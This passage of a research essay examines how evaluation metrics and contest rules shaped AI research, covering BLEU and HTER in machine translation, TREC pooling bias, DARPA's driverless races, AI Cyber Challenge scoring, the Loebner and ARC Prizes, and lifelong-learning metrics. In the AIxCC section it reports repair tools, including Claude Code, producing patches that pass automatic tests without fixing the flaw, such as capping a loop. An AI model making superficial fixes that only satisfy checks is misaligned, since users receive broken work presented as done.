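Counts are most useful for dating a change, which can rule out causes that came later. For example, the rise of probabilistic models in 1988 came before the joint workshops, so the workshops cannot have started it. Counts that follow named authors can also show whether people left when funding ended. Neither kind of count shows why an author changed methods, and neither the ACL archive nor Koch and Peterson's keyword counts identify which authors DARPA was funding.

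Linking authors to their contracts would allow a better test. A researcher could then compare the methods of authors DARPA funded with those of similar authors it did not fund, before and after the first scored evaluation in their subject, and see whether any difference lasted. Laboratories that joined the evaluations without DARPA funding would need to be counted as a separate group.

Even that test would miss some changes, because papers on the same topic can use different methods. SRI's papers on TACITUS and FASTUS both describe systems for filling in MUC templates, so a topic model would probably group them together. The test would then miss the clearest known case of a DARPA task changing how a team built its system.

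## Scoring the same systems in different ways

Re-scoring the same systems with a different metric can separate the effect of the metric from that of cheaper computers, which publication counts cannot do. The systems and the test material stay the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the metric. No other evidence on steering isolates the metric's effect as well. Rankings also reversed between metrics in DARPA's recent program on lifelong learning, but machine translation and document search have much longer records.

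### Human judges, 1992–1994

In *The DARPA Methodology*, Doddington (1992) explained on DARPA's behalf that the agency had tailored its whole translation program of the early 1990s to objective evaluation in order to "focus and direct the R&D effort." DARPA probably chose this approach partly because the speech tests had seemed successful.

The program paid for three different kinds of system. IBM's Candide used statistics to translate French into English without human help. Pangloss, from CMU and two other universities, used linguistic techniques and stored knowledge to translate Spanish, and its developers expected a user to help it with ambiguous passages. Dragon Systems' Lingstat combined statistics and linguistics to give an English speaker cues for translating Japanese.

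*The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the organizers tried to compare the machine translation systems. They first used a panel of professional translators, but dropped it because the translators were hard to assemble and rarely agreed. They then settled on three measures. For adequacy, English speakers went through a professional translation fragment by fragment and judged how much of its content appeared in the system's version. For fluency, they judged whether each sentence read like good English. For comprehension, they answered six multiple-choice questions about each passage. The organizers chose the fragment length carefully, because long fragments might have favored linguistic systems and short ones statistical systems.

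In January 1994, the Japanese translation systems ranked differently on the three measures, even though the same readers had judged the same translations. Lingstat came first of three systems in comprehension, with 0.509 on a scale from 0 to 1, but last in adequacy (0.147) and fluency (0.114). A funder that counted only fluency would have picked a commercial system from NEC instead.

In French, Candide beat the commercial system Systran in comprehension, 0.781 to 0.684, and its fluency score of 0.524 was close to the top score of 0.554. Human readers therefore gave a statistical system high scores well before researchers had an automatic metric that might have favored it.

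Which output to score may have mattered more than which measure to use. At first the laboratories also submitted translations that novice translators made with a system's help. These generally scored better than the automatic ones, but White and colleagues could not separate the system's contribution from the translator's skill or the quality of the on-screen tools. They also thought that no system then under development was likely to be used without human help. The organizers nevertheless stopped scoring assisted translations in August 1994. Doddington had argued for this in 1992, partly because he assumed that a system with good automatic output would also produce good assisted output. If he was wrong, the change denied Pangloss credit for what its developers had designed it to do. Without human help, it came last among the Spanish systems on all three measures in January.

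### How BLEU works

In January 1994, each of the 30 readers made about 769 judgments in a day. No laboratory could repeat that work after every change to its system. In 2001 IBM researchers with DARPA support introduced BLEU, which a computer can calculate in moments by comparing a translation with one or more human reference translations. BLEU was the main metric in NIST's translation tests for DARPA from 2002 to 2005 (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, *Edit Distance*, 2006).

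BLEU counts how many of the system's words, and its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in a reference. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the number of matches divided by the number of runs of that length in the output. Matches are "clipped," so a system that repeats a word gets credit only as often as the word occurs in a reference. A brevity penalty, BP, stops systems from scoring well with a few safe words. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c). With the usual equal weights,

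BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference translation is "the mayor said that the bridge will reopen on Tuesday," and a system translating from Spanish outputs "the mayor said the bridge will reopen the Tuesday."

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 2 words | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 3 words | 7 | 3 | 0.429 |
| 4 words | 6 | 1 | 0.167 |

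The output has three "the"s but the reference has two, so clipping removes one match. The fourth root of the product of the precisions is 0.446. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.895. Multiplying the two gives a BLEU score of 0.40.

A system that wrote "after Tuesday" instead of "the Tuesday" would also score 0.40, despite getting the date wrong. "The bridge reopens Tuesday according to the mayor" is a good translation, but it scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Real tests are less harsh because they add up matches over many sentences before dividing and often use four references. But a system that combines common phrases still has an advantage over one that uses less common wording.

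### Where BLEU and people disagreed

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) found in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that they could rearrange the pieces of one output from NIST's 2005 test, 18 words and punctuation marks long, in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its BLEU score. Most of those versions would make no sense to a reader.

They then compared BLEU with human scores for seven Arabic-to-English entries in the same test. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14 percent of the variation in human adequacy scores (R² = 0.14). Without the entry that people ranked first, it accounted for 87 percent.

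The other six entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts. For the exception, English speakers chose among possible translations of each phrase and edited the result. DARPA's organizers had stopped scoring this kind of assistance in 1994. Callison-Burch had written the description of the human-assisted entry for NIST, so he had reason to be dissatisfied with BLEU, but the human scores came from NIST's judges.

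A second comparison tested rule-based translation against statistical translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained one statistical system on 14 to 15 million words in each language from the European Parliament's proceedings. They trained another on one sixty-fourth of that material, an amount chosen to put its BLEU score slightly above that of the rule-based Systran, which scored lowest of the three. Three judges rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences. If BLEU were equally accurate for both kinds of system, Systran and the weaker statistical system should have received similar ratings, but the judges rated Systran much higher. The test sentences came from the same proceedings as the training texts, which would have helped the statistical systems match the Parliament's usual phrases.

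This is strong evidence that BLEU favored statistical systems over rule-based ones. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended it for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same kind. They also suggested re-examining work that had failed to raise BLEU scores, such as attempts to use grammar or to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word.

### Human editing in GALE

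DARPA's next large translation program, GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), ran from 2006 to 2011, and NIST carried out yearly evaluations. GALE replaced BLEU with a measure of how much a person would have to edit a translation to correct it. Przybocki and colleagues explain that nobody had shown that BLEU measured how useful a translation would be to its readers, whereas background studies had related the amount of editing to what military personnel could use directly.

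An editor who knows only English makes the fewest changes needed for the system's output to be understandable and mean the same as the reference. The resulting score, HTER, is calculated like the word error rate for speech, except that moving a run of words counts as a single edit, whatever its length.

"The Tuesday" needs one substitution, so its HTER is 1/10, or 10 percent. The paraphrase that scored zero on BLEU needs no edits, so it gets a perfect HTER of 0 percent. But "after Tuesday" also has an HTER of 10 percent, so HTER penalizes a wrong date no more than a clumsy article.

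Snover, Schwartz and colleagues (2006), at the University of Maryland and BBN, defined HTER and found that it agreed with human judgments better than automatic metrics did. BBN was also a GALE contractor, so a competitor again helped shape the test. In NIST's trial, HTER had an average correlation of 0.831 with careful human ratings, compared with 0.764 for BLEU. The trial used two systems, which NIST chose because they had performed best in its 2005 test, so it could not show whether HTER would be fairer to a very different design.

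GALE set a pass mark for the editing score. Language Log's *HTER* (2008) gives the targets for news text as at most 20 edits per 100 words for Arabic and 25 for Chinese. The targets applied to 90 percent of the material, not to the average. If 85 of a team's 100 documents met the target, the team would gain nothing by improving those 85 and would need to bring five of the other 15 up to the target.

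Results for Chinese were disappointing even against the easier target. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reports that BBN met or exceeded its yearly accuracy goals in the first two years and then received $13 million to continue. The article does not, however, give separate results for Chinese and Arabic.

The volunteers in NIST's first trial edited 530 to 830 words an hour, far too slowly for teams to check every change this way. Teams presumably kept using automatic metrics between the yearly evaluations, so BLEU could still influence their daily work after DARPA stopped using it to judge them.

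### What has replaced BLEU

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparisons. Its 2022 report on metrics, cited in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), was titled "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust." A neural metric is typically a network trained on earlier human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new translation.

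Neural metrics have brought back the old problem that automatic scoring can favor some kinds of system over others. Some translation systems now produce many candidate translations and keep the one that a quality-predicting network rates highest. The organizers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking might favor such systems, and said a human ranking would replace it.

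General-purpose language models are now also used to judge translations. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large models did well at comparing whole systems, but older metrics that use a reference translation did better on individual segments. Smaller models are catching up. The title of the 2026 findings, listed in *Hy-MT3* (2026), describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators."

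Human judgments still decide the final results. WMT (2026) planned to have human evaluators assess every system in its comparison except obviously bad outliers, without first using an automatic metric to eliminate weak entries. It ranks the metrics in a separate contest, by how closely they match the human scores.

### Pooled judgments at TREC

In document search, the answer key can be biased even if everyone accepts the scoring formula. NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) since 1992. It gives teams a collection of documents and a set of topics, and each team's system returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. Someone then has to decide which documents are relevant, but nobody can read half a million documents for each of 50 topics.

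TREC's solution is pooling. NIST collects the top documents, traditionally the first 100, from each of many entries, and an assessor reads everything in this pool. The scoring software treats all other documents as irrelevant. If a new system returns ten documents, six of them relevant, but three of those six never entered the pool, its official precision is 30 percent instead of 60. In *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates warn that old test collections may therefore lead researchers to give up promising ideas too early.

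In 1998, Justin Zobel devised a way to estimate how much lower an entry would have scored if it had not contributed to the pool. An evaluator deletes the relevant documents that no other entry found and scores the entry again. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that the average change was only 0.5 percent for TREC's 1996 collection and 2.2 percent for its 1994 collection. A stricter version, which deletes everything that only one team found, gave a change of 0.8 percent for the 1999 news collection, and 6.3 and 8.0 percent for two collections for searching across languages.

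### The system that searched differently

An entry in 2005 lost much more. Chris Buckley had built it for AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news articles. Most systems relied heavily on the words in a topic's title, but Buckley's used the 250 words most common in documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topic in an older collection. Its overall result was only slightly above the median, but it found 405 relevant documents that no other entry had contributed.

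When Buckley and colleagues removed those documents from the answer key, the system's mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top, fell from 0.266 to 0.202. This was a drop of nearly a quarter, though the system's results were the same. The next largest loss was 12 percent, and no other entry lost more than 8 percent.

They traced the problem to the size of the collection. Most rankings put documents containing the title words first, and a large collection has enough of these to fill the pool. On average, a title word appeared in 72 percent of the known relevant documents in AQUAINT, compared with 59 percent in the older collection for the same topics. Among the relevant documents that only Buckley's system found, the average was 53 percent. AQUAINT's assessors had also read only the top 55 documents from each entry. A deeper pool might have solved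 the problem for AQUAINT, but not for TREC's collection of 25 million web pages.

The web collection built in 2005 seemed fairly safe by the leave-out test, with an average change of 3.9 percent. But TREC had required teams to submit searches that started from the title words alone, and many teams were working on speed instead of new search methods. Title words appeared in 90 percent of the known relevant documents. Deleting one team's finds cannot expose documents that every team missed, so Buckley and colleagues concluded that the collection was suitable only for comparing systems that emphasize title words. The leave-out test is therefore weakest when a field's systems are already alike, because they tend to miss the same documents.

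### Neural search systems on an old answer key

In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested TREC's 1999 news collection on neural methods that did not exist when NIST built it. They ran three neural systems and two conventional ones. Assessors judged 3,842 previously unjudged documents, including some from old entries that had not contributed to the original pool, and found only 158 relevant. Adding the new judgments barely changed the ranking of 134 entries. One neural system rose from 52nd to 51st, another rose from 85th to 84th, and the third stayed at 96th.

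The 1999 collection was unusually good because its assessors had judged 86,830 documents and teams searching partly by hand had found 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic entry contributed. Voorhees and colleagues had trained the neural systems on other data and used them without tuning, so two of the three did worse than a standard word-matching method. Better-tuned networks might have found more unjudged documents, though the researchers thought this unlikely to change the result much. The finding shows that a funder can build a lasting answer key if it pays for enough judgments of documents retrieved by varied systems.

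Cheaper answer keys can still misrank systems. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) repeated the leave-out test with 11 current systems, removing one family of models at a time. Pairs of systems changed places eight times on one dataset, ten times on another, once on a third and never on a fourth. All 19 errors disappeared when a language model judged every new document, but the language model has its own biases. On a COVID-19 collection that specialists had judged, its judgments put only 78 percent of system pairs in the same order as the specialists' judgments did, when systems were scored on a common measure of ranking quality.

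### Pressure and response

A biased ranking shows that researchers were under pressure to build one kind of system, but not that the pressure changed what they built. This distinction matters most for rule-based translation. BLEU undervalued Systran, a rule-based system, in 2006, but companies and laboratories might have switched to statistical systems anyway, because those systems were improving and needed fewer hand-written rules.

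Teams' response to the metric shows most clearly in how they adjusted their systems. Most of the six automatic entries from 2005 used a procedure that set their internal weights to maximize their BLEU score. This was a limited kind of steering, since the teams had already chosen a statistical design and the procedure only tuned it. Some systems now go further by adding a whole component, a network that predicts translation quality, to choose among candidate translations.

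There is much less evidence about abandoned methods. Researchers who tried to add grammar or word senses reported that BLEU did not rise, but Callison-Burch and colleagues did not trace whether those researchers then gave up, or whether human judges would have preferred the results. Buckley built an unusual search system despite the pressure to match title words, and it received full credit because TREC included it in the pool. Someone who tried the same idea a year later would have seen a score of 0.202 and had no way of knowing that it should have been 0.266.

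## Prize competitions and what happened when their rules changed

Prize competitions can show how teams respond when organizers change the rules between rounds. But organizers usually change the budgets and test material too, and technology improves in the meantime, so comparing rounds never fully isolates the effect of the rules.

### DARPA's driverless races

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in ten hours or less. DARPA's *Rules* offered no other prizes or government contracts. Fifteen teams qualified, and the best vehicle covered about seven miles. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) quotes Tether, the agency's director, as saying, "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course." He wanted to get people interested in the problem.

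DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five of 23 vehicles finished. Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, averaging 19.1 miles per hour and beating its nearest rival by less than 12 minutes (Vision Systems Design's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge* gives the times). The prize was still for the fastest vehicle, as in 2004, so a new metric cannot explain the rise from no finishers to five. The teams had had 19 more months to work on their vehicles and learn from the first failures.

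DARPA also made the task easier by supplying the route. Two hours before the start, it handed out a file of 2,935 GPS positions, one every 237 feet on average, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that many teams simply copied the file to their robots. The vehicles needed their sensors mainly to stay on the road and avoid obstacles inside the corridor, and none had to read a map or choose between trails.

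Stanley's design suited that task. Its five forward-facing lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser light, could assess the ground only a short way ahead. To see farther, its software recorded the color of ground that the lasers had found to be flat, then searched camera images for the same color in the distance. It continually updated that color as the desert changed. The Stanford team also trained the software to interpret laser readings by having a person drive the vehicle and treating the ground it crossed as safe.

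Stanley could see farther, which let it drive faster and win the race. Carnegie Mellon took a different approach, having a large group of people spend the two hours before the start refining DARPA's route file, and its two vehicles came second and third. A 12-minute gap in a seven-hour race is weak evidence that learning was the better method.

For the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA moved the race to a closed air base and required vehicles to cover about 60 miles in six hours while obeying traffic laws, merging, parking and taking turns with other cars at intersections. Vehicles now had to watch for traffic from every side. Carnegie Mellon's winning car and Stanford's runner-up both carried a spinning 64-beam lidar that scanned all the way around. DARPA again supplied a map, which marked lanes and stop signs, so teams gained little by teaching their cars to read signs.

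The same two universities changed their sensors when DARPA changed the task, which is good but not conclusive evidence of steering, because the spinning lidar was not on sale in 2005 and might have helped in the desert too. Its inventor, David Hall of Velodyne, had entered the desert races himself, so DARPA's contests probably helped produce it. DARPA had also begun paying some teams up to $1 million to develop their cars.

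### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored a team

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, is far better documented. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. In an earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, systems had attacked one another's programs on a simplified operating system. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) explains that AIxCC instead had each system work independently on real open-source code. The two finals were nearly a decade apart, and language models arrived in between, so we can learn little about the effect of the rules by comparing the contests.

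AIxCC began with 42 entrants. A semifinal in August 2024 left seven, which competed in a final of about 143 hours in 2025. The scored projects contained 63 planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest analysis in *SoK*. They had the teams' code and the official competition database. They include members of three finalist teams and of the company that organized the contest, which gave them unusual access but also a stake in how the contest looks.

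AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set these values for the final:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| **Proof:** an input that makes the program crash or otherwise fail | 2 |
| **Patch:** a change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 |
| **Assessment:** a verdict on whether an automated report describes a real flaw | 1 |
| **Bundle:** a link between a proof, a patch or a report on the same flaw | Half the value of the proof and patch if it has both, plus up to 3 for a report |

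A bundle with a wrong link lost points instead of gaining them. Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily until they were worth half at the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through earned 4.5 points. AIxCC then multiplied a team's total on each project by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's counted submissions that were right. Suppose a team immediately submits a good proof and a good patch, worth 8 points, and also two patches that fix nothing. Half its submissions are right, so the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.9375. The team loses about 6 percent and scores 7.5.

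| What the team submits | Share right | Points before multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good proof and patch | 100% | 8 | 8.0 |
| The same, with two worthless patches | 50% | 8 | 7.5 |
| All four, with a correct bundle | 60% | 12 | 11.7 |
| All four, with a bundle linking the proof to a worthless patch | 40% | 7 | 6.1 |

The organizers wanted the multiplier to discourage guessing, but it barely penalized a team's first mistakes. A team with 8 points and no mistakes would lose only 0.1 by submitting a worthless patch and gain 6 from a good one, so even a patch with a one-in-fifty chance of being good was worth submitting. The penalty became severe only after many mistakes. A team with two right submissions and eight wrong ones would lose 41 percent of its score.

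### Design choices that followed from the scoring

The rules counted a second patch for the same flaw as a mistake, but not a second working proof, although the new proof replaced the earlier one and so earned less for speed. All seven teams submitted each new proof as soon as they had it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the scoring rules. Before submitting patches, four teams worked out the smallest set that would stop all the crashes they knew about. One of them, Shellphish, waited at least an hour before submitting, which reduced a patch's value by about 4 percent in a 12-hour window.

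This is the clearest evidence of steering in AIxCC. The same teams handled the two kinds of submission differently in the same week, so neither budgets nor new technology can explain the difference. However, the evidence covers only what teams chose to submit and when, not how they looked for flaws.

The rules also affected how teams checked their patches. A patch scored only if it stopped every crash that any team, or the organizers, had found for that flaw. *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by the second-placed security company Trail of Bits, explains that this rewarded fixing the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one particular input. Trail of Bits tested its patches against several crashing inputs. Two other teams fuzzed their patched programs for a few minutes, feeding them large numbers of altered inputs to see whether anything broke.

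Without such checks, bad patches were common. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general repair programs, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code. Experts who read the results found that, of the patches that passed every automatic test, 38 percent of Claude Code's and 46 percent of the other program's were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. The two highest-scoring teams in the contest still got 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong. AIxCC had people review patches after the final. A cheaper contest that relied on automatic tests would have rewarded many bad ones.

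Assessing reports earned few points, and there were only 13 to assess. Team Atlanta, the winner, set aside $500 of its $50,000 language-model budget for this task. Kim and colleagues say the team did this because the amount of work was predictable, so the low value of an assessment may not have been the reason. Three teams, including the winner, accepted a report mainly when it matched a crash they had found themselves, and never marked any report as false, so they earned nothing on the five false reports.

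### Patching without a proof

In the AIxCC semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had already proved. The *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required each patch to carry an identifier that a team received when its own proof scored. The organizers concluded that this rule was unfair to systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them, and dropped it for the final.

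Three of the seven finalists, Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, then entered systems that could patch a suspected flaw without proving it. They used this ability cautiously. Fuzzing Brain held such patches until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline, when a patch was worth just over 3 points. In its slides on the final, AIxCC lists 11 patches for previously unknown flaws in Java programs, including three without a proof.

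AIxCC had stopped requiring a proof with each patch, but Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, which came first and second, did not use the option to go without one. Kim and colleagues say they wanted a proof in hand so that their patches would be precise. The scoring gave them another reason, since a patch alone earned at most 6 points, while a proof, a patch and a correct bundle together earned 12. Given that difference, it is not surprising that most finalists kept working from proofs.

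Theori and Fuzzing Brain lost the most points to accuracy penalties, 16.3 and 13.5. Without these penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits for second place, which was worth $1.5 million more than third. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects, so patching without proofs shouldn't be blamed for the penalties. The bursts probably happened because the systems wrote patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

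AIxCC also lifted the semifinal's ban on custom language models, which Trail of Bits thought might be the most significant policy change. It had little effect because teams had no scoring incentive to use custom models. Two teams adapted open models, but only one used its model in the final. Adapting a model was expensive and might not have helped, while writing better instructions for a commercial model was cheaper and more predictable.

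### Why the better results do not vindicate the new rules

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86 percent (54 of 63) in the final. The share they patched rose from 25 to 68 percent (43 of 63). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that teams found, but that share is 80 percent (43 of 54).

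It would be tempting to credit the new rules, but a great deal changed at once:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Up to 42 | The best 7 |
| Time per project | 4 hours | 6 or 12 hours |
| Language-model budget | $100 per project | $50,000 in all, or about $940 per project |
| Own proof needed for a patch | Yes | No |
| Repeated proofs lower accuracy | Yes | No |
| Bonus for covering many kinds of flaw | Yes | No |
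| Points for bundles and report assessments | No | Yes |
| Custom language models | Banned | Allowed |

Commercial language models also improved during that year. The finalists might have done almost as well under the old scoring if they had still received the longer deadlines and larger budgets.

The final ranking is also a poor guide to which methods worked best. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, perhaps because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs but came sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a software bug.

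In laboratory conditions, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, and a simple repair program fixed about half. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that did only this, but reliably throughout, would have finished in the top three. DARPA had good reason to reward reliability, since nobody can use a security tool that keeps crashing. But a funder choosing which research to support next would learn more from which flaws each system found than from its rank.

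The scoring also did not reward teams for spending less. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 on computing and language models during the final, and no team used its full allowance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests add a track with tight limits, because small software projects cannot afford systems this expensive to run.

### The Loebner Prize

Private donors have also run competitions, with mixed success. The businessman Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, which went each year from 1991 to 2019 to the program that seemed most human in conversation. At first the organizers limited each program to one topic. The first winner chose "whimsical conversation," so judges could take an irrelevant reply as a joke.

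Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the goal was too distant for a yearly contest. He compared the contest to a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, when people would have tried to win by jumping with bigger springs. He thought a prize should reward real advances rather than the best trick available that year.

The Loebner Prize organizers dropped the topic limits in 1995, but programs built from hand-written patterns and stock replies kept winning for more than twenty years. The broader task did not change the methods because judges still rewarded a convincing imitation, which scripts could produce with little effort, so Shieber's criticism of the contest still applied.

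### The ARC Prize and its compute limit

The ARC Prize has a similarly distant goal but scores it differently. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, each showing a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so an entrant should not be able to prepare for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, began offering prizes in 2024, including $600,000 for the first team to solve 85 percent of a hidden set.

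The winner of the first ARC contest, held in 2020 before the foundation existed, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by trying enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, a method close to the springs in Shieber's example. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the winner's approach remained dominant for three more years.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe two rankings that the foundation ran that year on similar puzzles:

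| | Prize contest | Open ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per entry | About $10 | Up to $10,000 |
| Internet and commercial models | No | Yes |
| Best score | 55.5% | 53.6% |

The two rankings used different hidden puzzles, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but a thousand times more computing clearly raised scores very little. The limits did affect the methods. On the open ranking, Ryan Greenblatt reached 43 percent by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, which nobody could have done offline for $10. The best entries in the prize contest used small models and test-time training, which trains a model further on a puzzle's own examples just before it answers.

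Test-time training predates the prize. Chollet and colleagues first saw Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman use it on the puzzles in 2023, and it also did well on the open ranking, where computing power was plentiful. The prize seems to have selected an existing method and then sped up its development. MindsAI, the team that pioneered the method, raised its score from 33 to 55.5 percent during the five-month contest, and other teams worked out their own versions.

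MindsAI had the highest score in 2024 but won nothing because it chose not to publish its code, which the rules required of winners. The top prize went to a team that scored 53.5 percent and published its code. In 2025 the organizers tightened the rule. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), entrants would not learn their final score until they had released their solutions. MindsAI took third place that year and released its code. The new rule may have prompted the release, but Cole and Osman had described their method in a paper while the contest was running.

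The 2025 contest used harder puzzles, of which the previous year's methods solved only a few percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner solved 24 percent, at 20 cents per puzzle, by adding large amounts of artificial training data to the 2024 winner's approach. Scores fell on the new puzzles, but the winner still relied on test-time training. Outside the contest, a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 percent at $31 per puzzle, so by then extra spending did improve scores.

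The foundation also rewarded ideas that did not get the top score. In 2025 it gave $50,000 for the best paper and $25,000 for the best score. The winning paper described a network with only 7 million adjustable weights, which solved 8 percent of the harder puzzles, too few to earn a prize for its score. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the entrant Ronan McGovern then tried to adapt this kind of network to the contest's computing limit. The paper prize left room for promising methods that scored low, as Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan had wanted in speech recognition.

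### The 2026 results

Four teams passed 85 percent on the hidden puzzles in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen had the best score, 91.25 percent, and that all the winning solutions are public and run offline.

The computing limit also strongly shaped another leading entry. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open language model with 176 billion weights to write and test programs for each puzzle. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would need about 350 gigabytes of memory, but the contest's four graphics processors together had 96. To fit, Frieder removed parts of the model and stored most of the rest at three bits per weight, which reduced the memory needed to below about 70 gigabytes. The entry scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard.

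But the limit alone does not explain the progress since 2024. Open models had improved a lot, and the single processor entrants got in 2024 had only 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Frieder's model even after compression.

In March 2026 the foundation added ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as it grew longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard setup, which let a model carry selected notes forward.

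By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to a figure from the foundation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026) reports a standard score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude therefore leads on the standard setup, although Astra is well ahead if only their best published scores are compared.

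## DARPA's lifelong learning program and its five metrics

DARPA judged its desert races by finishing time alone. Its Lifelong Learning Machines program (L2M), announced in 2017 and since completed, gave every system five scores. Often one version of a system did better than another on some scores and worse on others, and the teams described what they changed after seeing the results.

Most machine learning systems stop learning once their developers release them. According to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), developers have to take a system offline and retrain it to teach it something new. Training it on the new material alone usually fails because of catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can ruin its performance on an old one. If the cassava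 foundation trained its network only on maize leaves, the network might no longer recognize a sick cassava plant. A lifelong learning system should learn tasks one after another, keep its old skills, and use them to learn new ones faster.

DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) quotes the program's manager, Hava Siegelmann, as wanting "paradigm-changing approaches" instead of incremental improvements. DARPA asked for ideas from biology, and one of the first teams studied how salamanders regenerate. The work eventually came together in five systems, each in its own simulated world:

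| Lead organization | Environment | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | AI Habitat (household interiors) | Recognizing and finding furniture |
| Teledyne Scientific | AirSim (drone flight) | Recognizing emergency vehicles and traffic equipment |
| HRL Laboratories | CARLA (driving) | Driving a car or a motorcycle |
| Argonne National Laboratory | L2Explorer (open world) | Finding targets, navigating, foraging |
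| SRI International | StarCraft II (strategy game) | Collecting resources, fighting |

Scores on a driving task can't be compared with scores on a furniture task, so the program needed measures that worked in all five environments. A test team from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed them with the research teams DARPA funded. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) is the main account of this work.

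### How the metrics work

Each system went through simulated "lifetimes" in which learning and testing alternated. In a learning block it practiced one task. In the test that followed, it attempted every task with its learning switched off. Four of the metrics are ratios, and the fifth is a difference:

| Metric | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Score on an old task in a later test − score just after its latest training | 0 |
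| Forward transfer | Score on an untrained task after learning another ÷ score before | 1 |
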